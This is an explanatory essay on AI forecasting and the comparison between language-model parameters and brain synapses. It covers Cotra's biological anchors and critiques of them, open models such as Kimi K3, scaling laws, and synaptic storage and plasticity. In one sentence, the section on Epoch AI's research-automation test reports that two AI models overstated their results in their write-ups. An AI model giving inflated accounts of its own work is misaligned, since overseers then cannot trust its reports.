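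One reader of the Astral Codex Ten review suggested a less flattering explanation, that perhaps a date around 2050 seemed respectable in 2020 and Cotra would have adjusted some other number if her estimate of algorithmic progress had led to an earlier one. Alexander answered that she had little choice, because the AlexNet study was the only usable one. The reader replied that when Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. This shows that the model had enough adjustable parts to produce an earlier date, though it doesn't show bias. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls changing the numbers in her spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030.

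### A rebuttal of the partial defence

One critic of Alexander's review thought it far too generous. The critic wrote that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct, and that Yudkowsky had done much better than Cotra by that standard. The critic also thought the evolution anchor's inclusion of worms was a warning about the method, since the amount of computing inside individual nematodes seems to have nothing to do with how people evolved.

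Alexander had said that the extreme anchors hardly matter because they cancel out. The critic compared this to an economist who predicts 2.5% growth but whose possible outcomes range from the Second Coming to the arrival of generous aliens. Those extremes might cancel out too, but a prime minister would be right to distrust the rest of the forecast. The comparison is not quite fair to the evolution anchor, which has some use as a ceiling. If a student could cheaply repeat all the computing that evolution used, it would be strange to expect AI to remain centuries away.

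The critic is more persuasive about how forecasters multiply guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But if one guess is wrong by a factor of a billion, the others won't offset the error. The medians of Cotra's anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, so if any one is right, most of them must be very wrong.

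The two also disagree about whether AI took the path that Cotra expected. Much of the recent progress came from letting models do more computing while they work on a problem, which doesn't count as training compute. The critic points out that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The critic thinks Yudkowsky had warned about exactly this kind of change. Alexander considers it real but too small to matter over the twelve orders of magnitude in Cotra's forecast. Others add that the extra computing costs money each time someone uses the model, so developers can't increase it indefinitely.

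The critic seems right that training compute has become a less complete measure of ability. But Yudkowsky's record is mixed too. He was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did, yet language models built on GPT-3's design have gone far beyond the level where he suspected they would stall. Alexander says Yudkowsky expected that either deep learning would succeed quickly or a new approach would replace it, and so far the first has happened.

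### How much the brain contributed

A rough calculation suggests that the choice of anchor mattered, although Alexander reports that the forecast barely changes if one removes every anchor except the medium-horizon network. Suppose effective compute was 10²³ FLOP in 2020, about the level of the largest training runs at the time, and then grew at a constant rate. The table gives the year when it would reach each anchor's median requirement.

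| Anchor | At 3.6-fold growth a year | At 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At the slower rate, using the evolution anchor instead of the human lifetime anchor moves the date by 23 years. At the faster rate, the difference is 12 years. Removing the high and low anchors made little difference to the mixture because they roughly balanced each other and Cotra had put most of the weight in the middle.

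The estimate of the brain's computing power matters even less. Cotra notes that a tenfold change in the model's FLOP/s changes the training requirement about a hundredfold, because a larger model also needs more data. If the brain performed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, the requirement for the neural network anchors would rise by a factor of 10,000. At 10.7-fold annual growth, developers would make that up in less than four years.

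This could be called robustness, since a forecaster doesn't have to know the brain's computing power precisely, and Carlsmith's range is very uncertain. But it also means that whether the date proves right or wrong would be only weak evidence about the brain estimate. The blogger Nostalgebraist made a related complaint, that Cotra's model mostly restated the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, developers can eventually afford any requirement, however large. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that Cotra's calculation still adds a date. That's true, but the date depends mostly on the growth rates.

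Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* describes a model much like Cotra's, but it estimates the training requirement without the brain. It uses scaling laws, which relate a network's size and training to how well it predicts its data. With Epoch AI's default settings, the median date is 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch AI also had newer data on spending and algorithms, so comparing the two forecasts doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the brain. Still, a forecast evidently doesn't need the brain to produce a date within the range people now discuss.

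In 2020, the brain was more useful as a reason to take large training runs seriously. It gave Cotra a physical example of general capability and a rough scale when few models did anything of economic value. Her error about algorithms doesn't weaken that use, but it is a reason not to read any of the anchors as a fixed threshold, because a better algorithm lowers the requirement even though the brain stays the same.

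The individual anchors are becoming testable. By the rough calculation above, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025, and the world economy isn't growing by 30% a year. This is evidence against the anchor that Cotra trusted least, though its distribution has a long tail. Effective compute should pass the short-horizon anchor's median in about 2028. Alexander considers that anchor ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and still aren't AGI. But Cotra's horizon describes the examples a model learns from, not the length of the tasks it can do. Cotra proposed the short-horizon anchor partly because skills learned on short examples might carry over to longer tasks, so a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word and could then work for hours would support it.

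Cotra's parameter estimate is easier to check than her date, because developers can count a model's parameters exactly. Under her neural network anchors, a transformative model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly one for each synapse in the brain.

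## Language models with fewer parameters than the brain has synapses

Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is the largest open-weight language model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a hundredth of the number in Cotra's neural network anchors. Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3*, reports that a company representative compared these parameters to the neural connections in a human brain. According to 崔 (2026), in *2.8万亿！全球参数最大的开源模型发布*, the representative also said that nearly 3 trillion parameters let the model put more knowledge into its "brain", so it knows more, thinks more deeply and answers more accurately.

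The brain has between 36 and 360 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters. This gap makes models like Kimi K3 the best available test of the claim that general capability requires as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

### Total and active parameters

Kimi K3 uses only 3.7% of its parameters on each token. Like most large open models of 2026, it is a "mixture of experts". Nearly all its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model's page on a site for sharing models, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, and two more experts process every token. The share of parameters used is higher than the 1.8% of experts the router picks because every token also passes through the two shared experts and the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier in the text.

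The parameter counts below, for some of the largest open models, come from Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* and *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | July and November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL (Xiaomi) | September 2026 | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion |
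| Ling 2.6 1T (Ant Group) | April 2026 | 1 trillion | 63 billion |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion |

The total parameter count is the natural counterpart of the brain's synapse count, since a synapse counts whether or not a signal is crossing it. The number of active parameters determines how much computing the model does. At two operations per active parameter, Kimi K3 needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and somewhat more when the text is long. Human speech runs at about 4.4 tokens a second if a token is three quarters of a word. At that pace, Kimi K3 performs about 10¹² FLOP/s, a thousandth of Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. Models that reason in writing before answering produce many more tokens, but Kimi K3 would have to produce nearly 5,000 a second to reach that figure.

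Even a model's total parameter count depends on what one includes. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a separate memory, so one could give its size as 552 or 748 billion. Raschka also lists a model from the Chinese company Meituan that keeps about 135 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters in lookup tables for short runs of text.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose the parameter counts of their leading models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models, whose parameter counts are known, about four months behind the best closed ones.

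### Proofs, a chip and a training method

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

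A month later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). This problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of terms, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

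Neither proof refutes the claim of necessity by itself, because nobody outside the companies knows how many parameters the models have. A closed model with 10¹⁴ parameters is physically possible. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts the storage for Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters at about 1.4 terabytes, with four bits per parameter. At the same precision, 10¹⁴ parameters would take 50 terabytes, which a large data centre could hold. But no company has said that it runs a model of that size.

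Kimi K3's achievements are less famous, but its size is public. Its developers (Kimi, 2026) describe a 48-hour run in which it designed a small chip, which they tested in simulation. In about two hours, it also reproduced a set of astrophysics results that would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. It checked more than 20 papers against each other, wrote over 3,000 lines of code and found inconsistencies in published formulas. It also edited 56 clips into a promotional video and matched the cuts to the music.

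Companies choose which demonstrations to show, so test scores are a useful check on them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Kimi reports 93.5% for Kimi K3, 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is broader and harder, Kimi K3 scored 43.5% and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3%. Kimi K3's developers acknowledge that both closed models are better overall.

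A network with at most 3% as many parameters as the brain has synapses can do skilled work in astrophysics, chip design and video editing. If general capability means competence across many unrelated tasks that a person could do at a computer, this refutes the claim that it requires a parameter for every synapse in the brain. The claim could still be true only if general capability means being able to do everything people can.

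Some intellectual work is still beyond these models. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave two models a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better, but they did not fully solve the task either, so part of the difficulty seems to be making an idea work, as well as having it.

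### Parameters, training compute and words

Kimi K3's predecessor is more useful for a full comparison with a person, because its developers published the amount of text it trained on. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 15.5 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. The training compute was therefore about

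6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 15.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The human figures in the table are the number of synapses in the brain, the amount of computation it does in 32 years at Carlsmith's central estimate of its speed, and Mordecki's estimate of the number of words a person encounters by adulthood.

| | Kimi K2 | Human | Model divided by human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters or synapses | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.001 to 0.01 |
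| Training compute or lifetime computing (FLOP) | 3 × 10²⁴ | about 10²⁴ | about 3 |
| Words | about 1.2 × 10¹³ | 10⁸ to 10⁹ | 12,000 to 120,000 |

Kimi K2 has far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, but it exceeds the brain slightly in training compute and greatly in the number of words it has learned from. Whether it has reached brain scale therefore depends on which measure is used.

The middle row is the least certain. Carlsmith's range for synapses is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so a lifetime could take 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Kimi K2's training compute could be well below the brain's lifetime total or hundreds of times above it. Newer models have probably used more. If Kimi K3 trained on the same amount of text as Kimi K2, its 104 billion active parameters would mean about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or ten lifetimes at the central estimate.

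The last row is lopsided partly because it counts only words. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. At that rate, two eyes open for 16 hours a day would send about 10¹⁵ bytes in 18 years. Kimi K2's training text comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes at roughly four bytes per token, or about a fifteenth as much. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and nobody learns law or chemistry just by watching the world, but children do learn how objects move and what people do.

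### What size does within a family of models

A model might make up for having few parameters by reading a great deal. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured this trade-off in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 networks of the same general design, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula for the loss L, which measures how badly a network predicts the next token:

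L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict every word of a text exactly. The other two terms are the added loss from having too few parameters and too little text. Both shrink as N and D grow, but each tenfold increase reduces them by less than the one before.

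DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a penalty of 0.052 for its size and 0.251 for its text, so adding text would help it far more than adding parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla with a quarter of the parameters and almost five times as much text, using about the same training compute. Its penalties are 0.083 and 0.163, for a total of 0.246 compared with Gopher's 0.303. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 67.5% to Gopher's 60%.

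In this formula, a larger network predicts better than a smaller one with the same design and training text. This is the best evidence for using the parameter count as a guide, and it resembles the pattern among related animals, whose brains are also built alike. But the formula has no threshold at the number of synapses in the brain or anywhere else.

The formula also predicts little benefit from increasing a network to brain size. Raising N from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ would lower the loss by about 0.03, however much text the network is trained on. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024, they got noticeably different constants but nearly the same gain. A gain of 0.03 raises the probability that the network gives to the right token by about 3% on average. This may matter more than it sounds, because the advantage multiplies to a factor of more than a trillion over a passage of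 1,000 tokens. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the networks Hoffmann and colleagues trained, so it is only a reason for doubt about brain-sized networks.

### The same ability from fewer parameters

The number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score has fallen quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracks the smallest model that scores above 60% on MMLU. In 2022 it was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and in 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction. The number halved about every three and a half months. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues found about the same rate across many open models in *Densing law of LLMs* (2025).

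The trend can't continue for long. Five more years at that rate would cut the parameter count from 3.8 billion to about 26,000, fewer than the synapses on one large pyramidal neuron. A model also has to store facts in its parameters, which limits how far it can shrink.

A better objection to using small models as evidence is that many of them, including Phi-3-mini, learn partly from text that larger models wrote. Phi-3-mini's success proves that 3.8 billion parameters can hold the ability, but a small model might not have been able to acquire it without a larger one to learn from. This supports the claim that a brain-sized network is necessary only if the larger model has to be as big as a brain, and PaLM had less than 1% as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

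Kimi K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, on two measures, although both models have 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. According to Kimi, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. On the developers' own test of long coding tasks, Kimi K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%. 问舟 reports that on Agent Arena, an independent ranking of how well models serve real users, Kimi K3 was 0.9% better than the average model and K3.1 Pro was 5.1% better, based on more than 17,500 sessions. Training isn't the only difference between the models, because the developers also replaced some attention layers with a kind that needs less computation.

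Kimi estimates that changes in design, data and training gave Kimi K3 about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, meaning it gets more ability from the same amount of computing. 崔 writes that simply adding parameters was not the main aim of Kimi K3's development, which goes somewhat against Moonshot's comparison with the brain.

More parameters may still help more with some tasks than with others. GLM-5.2, an open model from another Chinese company, has 744 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3. In Kimi's comparison, it scored 91.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, 2.3 points below Kimi K3. On SWE Marathon, a test of software engineering, it scored 13% and Kimi K3 scored 42%. The two companies trained their models differently, so size may not explain this larger gap. GPQA Diamond can't show much about the effect of size, because both models answer nearly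 all of its questions correctly.

Designers can also increase a model's computation without adding parameters by using the same layers more than once. Raschka describes several models that do this. In Inkling 2 Mini, each token passes through the first six layers once, the middle twelve three times and the last six once, making 48 passes through 24 layers. GLM-5.4 sends each token through 28 of its 78 layers twice.

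The most extreme case is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau presented in *Less is More* (2025). It has two layers and at most 7 million parameters, about as many as 230 pyramidal neurons have synapses. The network keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both in the form of numbers. It works in rounds:

1. It updates the notes six times, using the puzzle, the draft and the notes so far.
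2. It uses the notes to improve the draft.
3. It repeats the first two steps, up to a fixed limit, and gives the last draft as its answer.

One version of the network, trained on 1,000 sudokus and altered copies of them, solved 87% of a large set of very hard new ones. Another version scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model at the time, scored lower. The network scored only 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

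Each version can solve only the kind of puzzle it trained on, so none is generally capable. Sudoku is also a poor measure of machine intelligence, since a short program with no parameters can solve every sudoku by trial and error. The result does show that repetition can replace parameters when a task consists of applying the same few steps many times.

### The case for 10¹⁵ parameters

Some researchers still think that much larger models may be necessary. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses and its neurons behave in much more complex ways than artificial ones, so one synapse may be equivalent to many parameters. They consider it reasonable to suppose that human-level intelligence needs 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹, but say they don't know whether future AI will need such large models.

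The biological argument is only one of their reasons for wanting bigger machines. They expect developers would use larger models if they could afford to, because people have nearly always found uses for more memory. Hardware that could run enormous models cheaply would probably also run today's models more cheaply.

A network of the largest of these sizes would be hard to run on an ordinary computer. At one byte per parameter, 10¹⁸ parameters fill an exabyte. Wright and colleagues calculate that a computer reading a trillion bits per second would need 90 days to go through them once. By the same calculation, 10¹⁵ parameters would take a little over two hours. They propose instead building the network into a physical object, so that its parameters would never have to move. One example is a block of glass whose fine structure bends light to carry out the computation.

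The argument that a machine must be as large as a brain to match its intelligence works only if evolution found something close to the smallest possible design. The number of parameters needed for a given test score has fallen, which is evidence that early language models, at least, were far from the smallest possible design. The complexity of neurons doesn't show that the brain is close to it either, because a neuron can be very hard to imitate without doing a correspondingly large amount of useful work, as Carlsmith's example of the hurricane shows.

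Researchers have already tested a computer with a network of about the brain's size. In *BaGuaLu* (2022), Zixuan Ma and colleagues report that they trained a language model with 14.5 trillion parameters on a Chinese supercomputer and showed that the system could handle 174 trillion, a number they compare to the synapses in a human brain. They were testing the supercomputer and did not train the larger model to a useful level. Like the giant brain simulations, the larger model is a counterexample only to the literal claim that size is enough for intelligence.

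In April 2026, Wright and colleagues asked whether anyone who knows the brain would really expect 10¹² parameters to be enough. Kimi K3's performance suggests that a few trillion are enough for expert work with text and code. Wright and colleagues' hypothesis that more are needed is more plausible in the areas where people are still ahead, though not equally so in all of them.

People need far fewer words than language models do to learn a language. Larger networks learn more from each token, but by the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, even a network with infinitely many parameters would need about 320 billion tokens to match Chinchilla. That is less than a quarter of what Chinchilla was trained on, but still hundreds of times more than a person hears or reads by adulthood. If the formula is even roughly right, most of people's advantage must come from something other than their extra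 synapses, such as what they inherit, what they see and do, or a better way of learning. People also keep learning from their work for years, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use.

Physical skill is another weak point. Kimi describes a test in which K3.1 Pro developed a program to control a simulated human body with 402 muscles. At first the body collapsed within seconds, but after 167 rounds of work it walked for 11.2 seconds. Most two-year-olds walk better, though human engineers also find such a body hard to control. A bumblebee walks, flies and handles objects with about a million neurons, so a lack of parameters is probably not what makes machines clumsy.

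Invention is where more parameters could most plausibly help, because finding a new method may depend on connecting many distant facts. In its test of such a task, Epoch AI found a large gap between models and people. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed how many parameters its model in that test has, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether size affected the result.

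## What a synapse stores and how it changes

Comparing a model's parameters with a brain's synapses treats each synapse as a single number, its strength. In the best-studied case, that number has only about two dozen distinguishable values. But a synapse's effect also changes with every spike that reaches it, and the synapse may keep traces of its past that don't show in its present strength.

### Twenty-six sizes

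In the hippocampus, a region that helps to form new memories, most excitatory synapses sit on spines, which are tiny knobs on the branches of the receiving neuron. A synapse with a bigger spine head is stronger, so researchers can estimate strength from size. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) examined how precisely the brain sets this strength by comparing pairs of synapses that the same nerve fibre had made on the same branch. Both synapses in a pair had received the same signals and been exposed to the same responses from the receiving neuron. If this shared history set their strength exactly, they would be the same size, so any difference in size shows how imprecise the process is.

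A block of rat hippocampus about 6 micrometres across contained ten usable pairs, and tissue from two other rats contained seven more. In the typical pair, the standard deviation of the two volumes was 8.3% of their mean. When a fibre made synapses on two different branches, the figure was 39%, and the sizes were no more alike than those of random pairs.

The largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. The number of distinguishable sizes in that range is

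N = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

where 1.015 sets how much neighbouring sizes may overlap. With this overlap, an ideal observer would assign a synapse to the right size 69% of the time. Choosing one of 26 sizes takes log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits.

Some papers confuse the number of bits a synapse stores with its number of distinguishable states. Sharma writes that a synapse has roughly 4.7 such states, which would be only 2.2 bits. This error hardly affects Sharma's estimate that the brain can store 10¹⁵ bytes, because Sharma gives the estimate only to the nearest power of ten.

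The figure of 26 depends heavily on the method. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted 288 spine heads from the same block of tissue into bins and got 24 sizes, with a standard error of about 5. Some sizes were more common than others, so a synapse stored about 4.1 bits instead of the 4.6 that 24 equally common sizes would give. They also found that adding one very large spine head from an older study would raise the count from 26 to 39 with the 2015 method, but only from 24 to 25 with the new one.

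The number of distinct sizes also varies with place and recent activity. In another part of the hippocampus, spine heads came in only 10 distinct sizes, or about 3 bits, even after researchers had stimulated the synapses to strengthen them (Samavat et al., 2022, *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*). There were fewer sizes before the stimulation, and the increase lasted at least two hours.

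A single spike can't reveal which of the 26 sizes a synapse has, because a synapse often releases no transmitter (signalling molecules) at all when a spike arrives. If it releases some with probability p, averaging out the randomness to within 8.3% takes

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)

spikes. That is about 1,300 for p = 0.1, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. Bartol and colleagues used this calculation to argue that a synapse must average over minutes of activity to reach such a precise size.

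### Bits in a brain and in a language model

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct measurement of how much a parameter can store. The team trained small language models on strings of 64 symbols, each drawn at random from a set of 2,048. Each symbol contains log₂(2,048) = 11 bits, so a string contains 704 bits. No general rule can predict these bits, so a model can do better than guessing only by memorising them. The amount memorised is the number of bits in the data minus the number needed to encode the data using the model.

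As the researchers added strings, the amount the model memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits were not used to store memorised data.

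Applied to Kimi K3 and to the usual range for human synapses, these figures give the following totals.

| | Units | Bits per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | 4.7 | 59 to 590 terabytes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 × 10¹² parameters | 3.6 | 1.3 terabytes |

By this calculation, the brain can store between 47 and 470 times as much as the model. Dividing the number of synapses by the number of parameters gives a ratio of 36 to 360, so converting to bits raises the estimate by only about 30%.

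Both figures in the middle column are uncertain. Morris and colleagues measured models with at most 20 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has 140,000 times as many. Other tests gave lower numbers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which was based on invented facts instead of random strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels. The brain's figure comes from 17 pairs of synapses in one region of the rat brain.

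More seriously, the two figures measure different things. Bartol and colleagues counted how many settings a synapse has, while Morris and colleagues measured how much a trained model could reproduce. A 16-bit parameter has enough settings to store up to 16 bits, but the models reproduced only 3.5 bits per parameter. Nobody knows what share brains lose, but if it were as large, they would recover about one bit per synapse, and the brain's lead over Kimi K3 would shrink to between 10 and 100 times.

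Multiplying bits per synapse by the number of synapses can also give the wrong total. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, a theoretical study of a simple memory network, finds that synapses can jointly store information that none of them stores alone. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains that a brain can also store information by growing a synapse in one place instead of another. If a new synapse could have connected to any of 10,000 neurons, its location could carry up to log₂(10,000) ≈ 13 bits, nearly three times as many as its size can.

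The amount a system stores also does not measure its ability. A model full of random strings has used all its capacity and can do nothing useful. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models began to learn general patterns only once there was too much text to memorise. Some of a model's ability therefore comes from having too little capacity to memorise all its data.

### A burst of spikes

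A synapse's strength also changes from one spike to the next. These changes, called short-term plasticity, last from milliseconds to minutes. When a spike arrives, calcium builds up in the end of the sending fibre and strengthens the synapse by making the next spike release a larger share of the available transmitter (facilitation). But the spike also uses up some of the transmitter, which weakens the synapse until the supply is replaced (depression).

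Misha Tsodyks, Henry Markram and colleagues described both effects in the 1990s with two variables. The share of the available transmitter that a spike releases is u, and the amount available is x, with 1 for a full supply. Between spikes, both return to their resting values:

du/dt = (U − u) / τ_f

dx/dt = (1 − x) / τ_d

Here U is the resting value of u, and τ_f and τ_d are the times over which facilitation and depression fade. When a spike arrives, u rises to u + U(1 − u), the synapse releases u·x, and x falls by that amount. The effect on the receiving neuron is J·u·x, where J is the lasting strength that learning has set. When people compare a synapse with a parameter, they mean J.

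In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Tsodyks used U = 0.2, τ_f = 1.5 seconds and τ_d = 0.2 seconds to model synapses in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and short-term memory. The table shows five spikes, 20 milliseconds apart, arriving at a rested synapse with these values. The last two rows show the effect of one more spike after one or five seconds of silence.

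| Spike | Share released (u) | Transmitter available (x) | Released (u·x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| After 1 second of silence | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| After 5 seconds of silence | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

During the burst, the synapse runs short of transmitter, and by the fifth spike it has only a third of its original effect. A second later, the supply has recovered but the calcium has not yet cleared, so a spike has 59% more effect than the first one. After five seconds, the synapse is almost back to normal. The lasting strength J stays the same throughout, but the effect of a spike varies almost fivefold. The virtual fly's brain model has no such plasticity, so each of its connections has the same effect every time.

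The exact numbers depend on when u is read in the sequence. Tiddia, Golosio and colleagues (2022), in *Simulations of working memory spiking networks driven by short-term plasticity*, follow the order used in the table and note that reading u just before the spike gives weaker synapses.

Short-term plasticity adds few quantities to a model. Taher, Torcini and Olmi (2020) explain in *Exact neural mass model for synaptic-based working memory* that u and x depend only on the spikes of the sending neuron, so one pair of values can serve for all of that neuron's outgoing synapses. A brain-sized model would then need two extra numbers for each of its 86 billion neurons, a tiny addition to its 10¹⁴ or more synaptic strengths. But those two numbers are dynamic state, meaning they change while the model runs and affect what it does next, so it can respond differently to the same input depending on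 what happened a second ago.

### Remembering while neurons are quiet

Mongillo and colleagues proposed that the brain uses this leftover facilitation for working memory, the ability to keep something, such as a telephone number, in mind for a few seconds. The usual explanation was that neurons representing the number keep firing until the person has dialled it. In their theory, the neurons can fall silent because their synapses stay facilitated for a second or so and preserve the memory.

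Tiddia and colleagues rebuilt the model with 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons. It contains five groups of 800 excitatory neurons, each representing one item, and earlier learning has already strengthened the connections within each group. The model remembers an item as follows:

1. An outside signal makes one group fire for about a third of a second, which raises u in its synapses and uses up transmitter.
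2. The signal ends, and the group goes quiet. The transmitter recovers quickly, while u stays high.
3. The group's connections are now stronger than those of the other groups, so ordinary background activity is enough to set off a short burst.
4. The burst raises u again and uses up transmitter, and the cycle repeats.

Several groups of neurons can take turns bursting, which lets the network hold more than one item. Mi, Katkov and Tsodyks, in *Synaptic Correlates of Working Memory Capacity*, used the theory to explain why most people can hold only about four. They calculated that the limit rises as synapses take longer to recover from depression, relative to how long the currents they produce last. If they are right, a brain with more neurons would not necessarily hold more items.

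Some good evidence supports the theory. Synapses between neurons in the prefrontal cortex show facilitation lasting hundreds of milliseconds. Animals can also keep an item in mind when the extra firing stops for a while. Much of the apparently continuous firing may come from the way researchers average their data. If a neuron fires one short burst at a different moment in each of 100 trials, the average looks like steady activity, although the neuron was silent most of the time. Taher and colleagues write that most neurons fire sparsely while an animal waits to respond.

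Researchers at MIT trained artificial networks on a working-memory task that an animal had also performed. According to Neuroscience News' *Holding Information in Mind May Mean Storing It Among Synapses*, the networks could hold the information with or without short-term plasticity, but only those with it produced activity like that in the animal's brain.

The evidence against the theory comes mainly from decades of recordings in which neurons in the prefrontal cortex fired more while an animal held something in mind. In some experiments, the firing was specific to the remembered item and continued despite distractions. A small share of neurons fire persistently even within a single trial. Tiddia and colleagues also cite experiments in which animals failed the task when something interrupted the activity, which is hard to reconcile with the reports of memories that survived a pause in firing.

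Both mechanisms may well be at work. Taher and colleagues' model can hold an item through either occasional bursts or continuous firing. In 2019, Nicolas Masse and colleagues trained artificial networks with short-term plasticity and found that they could hold an item with little firing if the delay was short. When a task also required the networks to transform the item, they relied more on continuous firing. Facilitated synapses can't store something completely new by themselves, because the model needs groups of neurons that earlier learning has already linked.

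### How long a memory can last

Facilitation fades within seconds, so lasting memories must depend on slower changes. New memories also pose a problem because they alter the same synapses that hold the old ones.

Theorists underestimated how quickly new memories overwrite old ones until they tried to build hardware. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, describes a project led by Daniel Amit around 1990 to put a memory network on an electronic chip. Calculations from the 1980s had suggested that the number of memories would grow in proportion to the size of the network. On the chip, overwriting was so fast that the network could store almost nothing. The calculations had ignored the limits on how strong or weak real synapses, like parts of a chip, can get.

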